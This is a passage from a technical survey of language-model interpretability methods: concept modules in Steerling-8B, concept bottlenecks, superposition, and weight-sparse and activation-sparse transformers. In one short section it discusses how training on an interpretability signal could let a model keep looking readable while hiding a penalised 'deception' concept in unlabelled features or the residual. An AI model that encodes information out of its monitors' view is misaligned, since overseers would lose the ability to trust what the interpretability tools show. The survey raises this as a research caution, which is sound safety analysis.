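Guide Labs suggests that a larger hidden state has room for a big concept vocabulary alongside the unlabelled features, and that training on more text makes each concept's meaning clearer. The first suggestion fits the capacity account of negative transfer, in which tasks stop interfering with each other once the shared layer is big enough. The second is consistent with how gradients reach the concept vectors, which get their meaning from predicting text. A developer with a fixed budget cannot optimize every metric at once, because training a bigger model on fewer tokens improves separation but worsens alignment.

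Madsen and colleagues report that three metrics were close to their forecasts and that independence did better than its forecast. This is true of the forecasts based on compute. The two-variable formula explained more of the variation among the small models than compute did (an R² of 0.62 to 0.94, compared with 0.49 to 0.75), but the measured independence loss was two and a half times what that formula predicted. Independence also depends heavily on the stage of training. In the small diffusion models, the final stage cut it by a factor of 3 to 10. That stage lowers the learning rate, phases out true labels for the known concepts and limits how many concepts can be active, so a forecast has to match the training schedule as well as the scale.

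These trends do not show that concept training made the backbone more readable, because an ordinary model has no concept module and so cannot be scored on these metrics for comparison. A larger backbone might support better concept detectors even if no concept gradient reached it. One control is to train a concept module on such a backbone, with the gradient stopped at h. If its detectors were just as accurate and its vectors just as well aligned, concept training would have changed only the readout, not the backbone's features.

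### When interpretability and capability came apart

The clearest case is Madsen and colleagues' experiment on teacher forcing in a model with about 1.5 billion backbone parameters. They began by always feeding true known-concept labels forward, then gradually reduced the share of true labels to half in one run and to zero in another. Capability was about the same in both runs, as measured by validation loss, HellaSwag accuracy and a graded version of the MMLU score. But alignment climbed to about 3.7 in the first run and stalled near 2.6 in the second.

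The likely explanation is how gradients reach K_i. With true labels, the vector for "legal language" enters the sum when the text is legal, so language modelling trains it to favour legal words. Without them, the detector's early mistakes weaken that association, and the residual cancels much of what is left. Timing also seems to matter. Mid-training later reduced the share of true labels from a half to zero in the 8B model, and alignment rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77, so vectors that have already acquired a meaning can apparently keep it without true labels.

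For the unknown concepts, the same change, letting teacher forcing fall to zero, had the opposite effect: validation loss and HellaSwag performance became slightly worse, and concept contribution slightly better. These results do not establish a general rate of trade-off between interpretability and capability.

The other case appeared only at full scale, in the 8B run. Independence loss stayed low for about two-thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7. Over the same period, validation loss stayed roughly level, and HellaSwag and PIQA held near their best scores. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the known and unknown concepts had become entangled, meaning they carried overlapping information. They attribute this to increasingly heavy masking of the input and the decline in teacher forcing. However, MMLU fell during the period of heavy masking, so the rise in independence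 loss was not completely separate from changes in capability.

The small ablations had shown no problem with independence, but one could have been present without being detected. Those runs used only 20 to 30 billion tokens, compared with 1.2 trillion for the full run, and their interpretability metrics were contribution and alignment.

Some of the rise in independence loss may reflect larger vectors rather than more overlap. Concept contribution rose at the same time, reaching 0.85 by the end of pretraining, so the concept parts were probably growing relative to the residual. Such growth raises the loss even if the correlation stays the same. A measure that ignores vector size would distinguish the two explanations.

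Mid-training lowered independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but fine-tuning the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.86, above its pretraining peak. Contribution and alignment improved slightly during fine-tuning, to 0.89 and 3.81. A single interpretability score would not have shown that independence worsened while the other two measures improved. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may change more abruptly between a user's message and the assistant's reply than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text, which would make them harder to predict.

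### Do the features match their names?

*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) compares supervised ("known") and unsupervised ("unknown") concepts in the same network. On coherence measures computed from the model's representations, known concepts mostly scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and unknown ones around 0.20 to 0.30, with a lot of overlap. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful. The unknown concepts included British spellings, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. Supervision may have produced more coherent features, but the model also learned many nameable ones without it. The comparison is not quite fair to the unknown concepts, because their vectors have to share 256 directions in the design that Madsen and colleagues describe.

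Coherence and alignment both concern a concept's vector, and so its effect on the output. Locality concerns whether the right part of the input activates the concept. For example, a wing-colour detector respects locality if it depends on the wing and not on the rest of the photograph. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), by Raman and colleagues, examines this property.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues examined bird classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. The map for the "leg colour" concept did not focus on the leg. The map for "wing" covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training, so competition between the species and concept losses cannot be the only cause.

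*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar results with another saliency method. The model often used the bird's eye to predict many unrelated concepts. Occasionally a map looked right. For example, the map for a dagger-shaped bill highlighted the bill. But the same pixels also influenced other concepts, so a user who saw only that map could easily trust the model too much.

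The labels are probably part of the reason that models predict concepts from the wrong region of an image. If every photograph of a species carries the same attribute labels, any cue that identifies the species predicts all its attributes, and the network can minimize the concept loss without using the wing. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation with chest x-rays. When all x-rays in a class shared their concept labels, the models used very similar input features for every concept. When x-rays were labeled individually, the models used distinctly different features, though for some concepts these still lay outside the correct region. The class-level evidence is limited because the sequential models in that comparison predicted their concepts with only 60% to 74% accuracy.

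Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. But Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts in their audit instead of using saliency maps, and their results agree with the saliency findings.

Language models could have a similar problem. Steerling's pretraining labels apply to chunks of about 150 tokens of web text or 256 tokens of code, and a single active token is enough to satisfy a label. If two concepts nearly always occur in the same chunks, a detector for one gets nearly the same concept loss as a detector for the other. For example, a "legal language" detector could respond to the layout of law firms' websites and still match most of its labels. A test for this would change the legal wording while keeping the layout, then change the layout while keeping the wording.

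Madsen and colleagues tested the concept names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in text with a given label, but not the label itself. They judged 55% of the lists they rated to form a recognisable concept and 17% to be incoherent. In a second stage, raters scored possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. This is good evidence that the library contains ideas people recognise. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling's activations, so the study does not show that the model's own features match the names.

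### Does training on the signal make it less trustworthy?

A sceptical reader raises a more basic objection in a GreaterWrong forum post about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B. Training a model on an interpretability signal could make it look interpretable even if the attributed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The reader calls training a model on the signal used to inspect it "The Most Forbidden Technique".

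In Steerling, each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual, so we can calculate how much the concept "legal language" added to the score for "court" instead of estimating it.

However, the decomposition is exact by construction, so it would be exact even for meaningless concepts. Suppose the hidden state gives "court" a score of 6, with 2 from "legal language", 3 from the other concepts and 1 from the residual. If the legal vector is replaced with a random one that contributes −4, the residual becomes 7 and the parts still add up to 6. The decomposition also covers only the last linear step, not how the backbone computed the hidden state. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim to make the whole model understandable. They also accept that a "sports" variable could carry hidden information about gender, a form of leakage, while the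 arithmetic remained correct.

Steering tests give a better answer because they change the model's computation and measure the effect. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states at masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards. A language model then gave the generated text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The table shows averages for 72 randomly chosen concepts. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low when either score is low.

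| Method | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (pretrained model) | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt (pretrained model) | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, pretrained model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The vectors have effects that match their names, so the strongest version of the objection is wrong. An earlier test with a larger sample, reported in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while quality fell from 1.63 to 1.37.

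For about a third of concepts, adding the concept's vector to the pretrained model's hidden state did not trigger that concept's detector at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of injected vectors in pretraining. One might also expect this result when the concept loss trains the detector but not the vector.

Mid-training addressed the mismatch directly in four short steering phases. One new loss rewarded the detector for responding to an injected vector, and another rewarded the model for then producing words typical of the concept. The improved steering scores therefore partly measure success at a trained task, and alignment was now partly trained directly. However, an ablation suggests that most of the gain in concept score came from the rest of mid-training. A 10-billion-token mid-training run without the steering phases raised the score from 1.07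 to 1.21. Adding the phases raised it only to 1.24, but raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14.

Mistral Small 3.1, the language model that scored the steered text, also wrote the concept names, so it may match text to those names more readily than a person would. The tests also did not include steering vectors extracted from an ordinary model after training, so they show that Steerling's concept vectors work, but not that concept training was necessary to get working vectors. Nor do they show how much the model relies on a concept when nobody injects it.

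The objection would be stronger if developers trained a model to avoid particular concepts. Steerling's concept loss rewards agreement with labels on existing text, so hiding a concept would not lower the loss. But Madsen and colleagues propose that future reward objectives could target which concepts a model uses to make decisions. Penalising a "deception" concept, for example, could train a model to encode the same information in its unknown concepts or its residual.

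## Constraining the whole computation: the cost of sparse weights

A concept module such as Steerling-8B's makes only the last step of the computation readable, and the earlier layers are as hard to follow as those of any other language model. A group at OpenAI instead restricted every layer so that people could follow the computation from input to output. Researchers look for concepts after training rather than naming them in advance, and they hope the network is simple enough for them to find some. The loss of capability is far larger than the roughly 3% of training operations that Steerling's module takes up.

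### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between tokens and layers of neurons that process each token separately. Many of these neurons are hard to interpret because they stand for more than one thing. In the Anthropic paper *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Their favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions instead of one neuron each.

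A small example shows why training might favour this. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and there are three useful features, each present in 1% of tokens. If each feature needs its own dimension, only two fit, and the layer fails to represent the third whenever it occurs. But the three features can instead point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one of them is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are cos 120° = −0.5. A neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs turns those two into zero, so all three readouts are correct. Errors arise only when features occur together, which happens in about 0.03% of tokens if the features are independent.

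Overlapping directions therefore make errors about thirty times rarer, but neither dimension corresponds to a feature. A network without superposition has to drop features or add dimensions, so forbidding superposition should reduce capacity. Tasks that share a layer similarly compete for space, but features that rarely occur together can share that space with almost no loss.

Ordinary networks may be less opaque than this account suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features in a trained network. If they are right, a network built to avoid superposition has less room to improve on the interpretability of an ordinary one.

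### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition by changing the function that each layer applies to its neurons:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A signal spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

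Sparse weights made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. A developer would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match an ordinary model's performance. Larger models lost more performance, which is the opposite of what Madsen and colleagues report for concept modules.

Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, and the performance loss disappeared. The share of neurons that a person could quickly explain still rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in their largest models. But they suspect that at least part of the recovered performance came from superposition returning. For example, the softmax step turns the spread-out signal (1, 1, −1, −1) into about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), and normalisation restores it to (1, 1, −1, −1). As with leakage in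 concept bottlenecks, the constraint may appear not to reduce performance because the network bypasses it.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron that can connect to only a few channels (dimensions of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer) can't easily spread a concept across many of them.

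To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, a group of neurons and channels that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights connecting the parts of the circuit.

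The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

One of the simplest circuits closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where it raises the probability of the matching mark. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

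Other behaviours were harder to interpret. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar capability, which suggests that the two kinds of model may work in similar ways. But the six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description add more than 1,200. Each of the three circuits the researchers studied by hand took about a day of work.

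### The frontier and the compute bill

Gao and colleagues plot capability, measured by pretraining loss, against circuit size. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed and the network gets wider, the circuits shrink and the loss falls. A wider network has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

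Scaling has not removed the trade-off, however. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Longer training did not generally help either, because it lowered the loss but made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. By the estimates given earlier, public improvements in model design and data from 2019 to 2025 were together equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute. Gao and colleagues don't break down the extra compute by source, but their account suggests three sources, which differ in how far they might be reduced.

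First, AI chips are poorly suited to sparse weights, because they get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the general-purpose units about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights do not form solid blocks, so a developer can either multiply all the zeros at full speed or skip them at about a sixteenth of that speed. Based on those speeds alone, skipping should be faster once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%. They argue that even chips built for sparse weights could not match dense ones, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any multiplier takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

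Optimisation problems, which Gao and colleagues consider tractable, further increase the compute needed for training. Many neurons die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input, and the compute used on them is wasted. The models also train best if they start dense and become sparse gradually over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Even a fully sparse model needs dense arithmetic to learn. Training multiplies three pairs of matrices for each layer of weights, and the product that gives the weights' gradient involves two dense matrices. Even if the other two products took no compute, the total would fall only about threefold. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) describes a reimplementation of the training code that ran about three times as fast, so some savings may be easy to find.

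The constraint itself accounts only for the extra compute that would remain with ideal chips and an ideal training method. That part may be much smaller than the reported total. Suppose that a sparse model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 is as capable as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. Multiplying all the zeros would then make the sparse model use 1,000 times as much compute, or 100 times as much with 1 nonzero weight in 100. These factors match the range that Gao and colleagues give, although they do not say they calculated it this way. A direct test would compare sparse and dense models with equal numbers of nonzero weights, after tuning both equally well.

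### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable models. They hope to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for the same mechanisms in larger dense models. A forum post about the project, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the expense of training "a terrible cost" and treats the need to train new models as a drawback.

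One way to avoid that drawback is to train a sparse model to help interpret an existing dense one. Before each attention layer and each layer of neurons, a "bridge" translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's and back. Training penalizes inaccurate translations, and it also penalizes hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, when their predictions differ from those of the dense model alone.

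Gao and colleagues tested the idea on the quotation-mark task. They found the channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quote, changed its value from double to single, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

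If bridges work at scale, the dense model would keep all its capability, and the only extra requirement would be to train a sparse companion once. So far, the evidence for bridges is two edits to a four-layer model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a post announcing the research, lists two ways around the inefficiency of sparse models, which are to extract circuits from dense models or to find more efficient methods of training for interpretability. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

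### How much interpretability the compute buys

A small circuit is useful only if it shows how the full model works. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only some of them did on a third. Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. Training gave the model no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the algorithm had apparently assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

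In another test, Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name, in which the final pronoun should match the first name. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits implemented a different rule, such as predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

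Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Drori's version also replaced deleted parts with zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on pruning, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a method that passes these tests.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights without pruning the model. They set one weight to zero and find where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the effect of zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25%. Rules that apply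 to more than half of the text do not count.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on a new sample of text, and the share whose rule passed reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
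| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is a safer guide than the paper's abstract, which puts the interpretable share of weights in sparse models at 12 to 31%. It shows a clear advantage for sparse models, but also that most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable explanation. The true interpretable share may be higher, because the rules mostly use a few neighbouring tokens and rarely capture conditions such as "inside an open string". However, a rule explains when a weight matters, not what it does.

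The comparison does not hold capability constant, either. Drori's dense model has the same architecture as the sparse one but no sparsity constraint, so it probably predicts text better. A smaller dense model with the same loss as the sparse model would be a fairer control.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Another approach leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the width of the neuron layers and the number of neurons, K, that could be active for each token. They fitted the loss to

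L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by the length of the hidden state. According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that highly sparse models may therefore not have to give up performance.

However, the 2.3 figure compares a sparse model with a sparser one. Their main model, with K = 8 and M = 32, had the same loss as a dense model with M = 4, so the full constraint required layers eight times as wide. The model has to compute every neuron's input before it can choose the top eight, but it can skip the inactive neurons after that. By this estimate, its neuron layers need about four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's, which is still far less than 100 times.

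The main model's neurons were much more readable than those of a dense model. A language model described what activated each neuron, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A dense model as wide as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width. Dead neurons could limit how far this approach scales, since they made up 3.5% of the main model's neurons but 22.9% when the layers were twice as wide.

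Mixtures of experts reduce the computation needed for a wider layer by dividing it into many small networks, called experts, and using a router to send each token to only a few of them. Ordinary mixtures are built for efficiency, and their routers learn to spread the load evenly, not to group related meanings. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues describes several versions designed for interpretability. MoE-X makes the activity inside each expert sparse, while MONET and MxD divide the layer into hundreds of thousands of tiny experts in the hope that each will specialise in one feature. With so many experts, training can easily leave some overloaded and others hardly used.

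*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) takes this to the limit by making each expert a single neuron with no activation function. For each token, the router picks eight neurons in each of several parallel groups, and it can search a very large pool with little compute. Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters at four compute budgets, from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, and they reached lower perplexity than models with dense layers. Removing the activation function makes each neuron simpler to analyse, and it also improved the model. At the largest budget, perplexity was 18.2 without an activation function and at least 20.6 with one.

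In this design, sparse models are more capable than dense ones at equal compute, although they need more memory to hold their extra parameters. The evidence that they are easier to interpret is much weaker. Schug examined a four-layer model trained on children's stories and found that it processed characters' names with similar sets of neurons, and that the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. But the words whose sets most resembled the one for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Unlike Korznikov and colleagues, Schug did not score the neurons against those of a dense model.

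Sparse activity leaves the connections between layers dense. The forum post about OpenAI's project gives this as the main reason to use sparse weights despite their drawbacks, since sparse weights guarantee that the features themselves interact sparsely. With sparse activity alone, people may be able to name a model's neurons but not follow its computation from one layer to the next.
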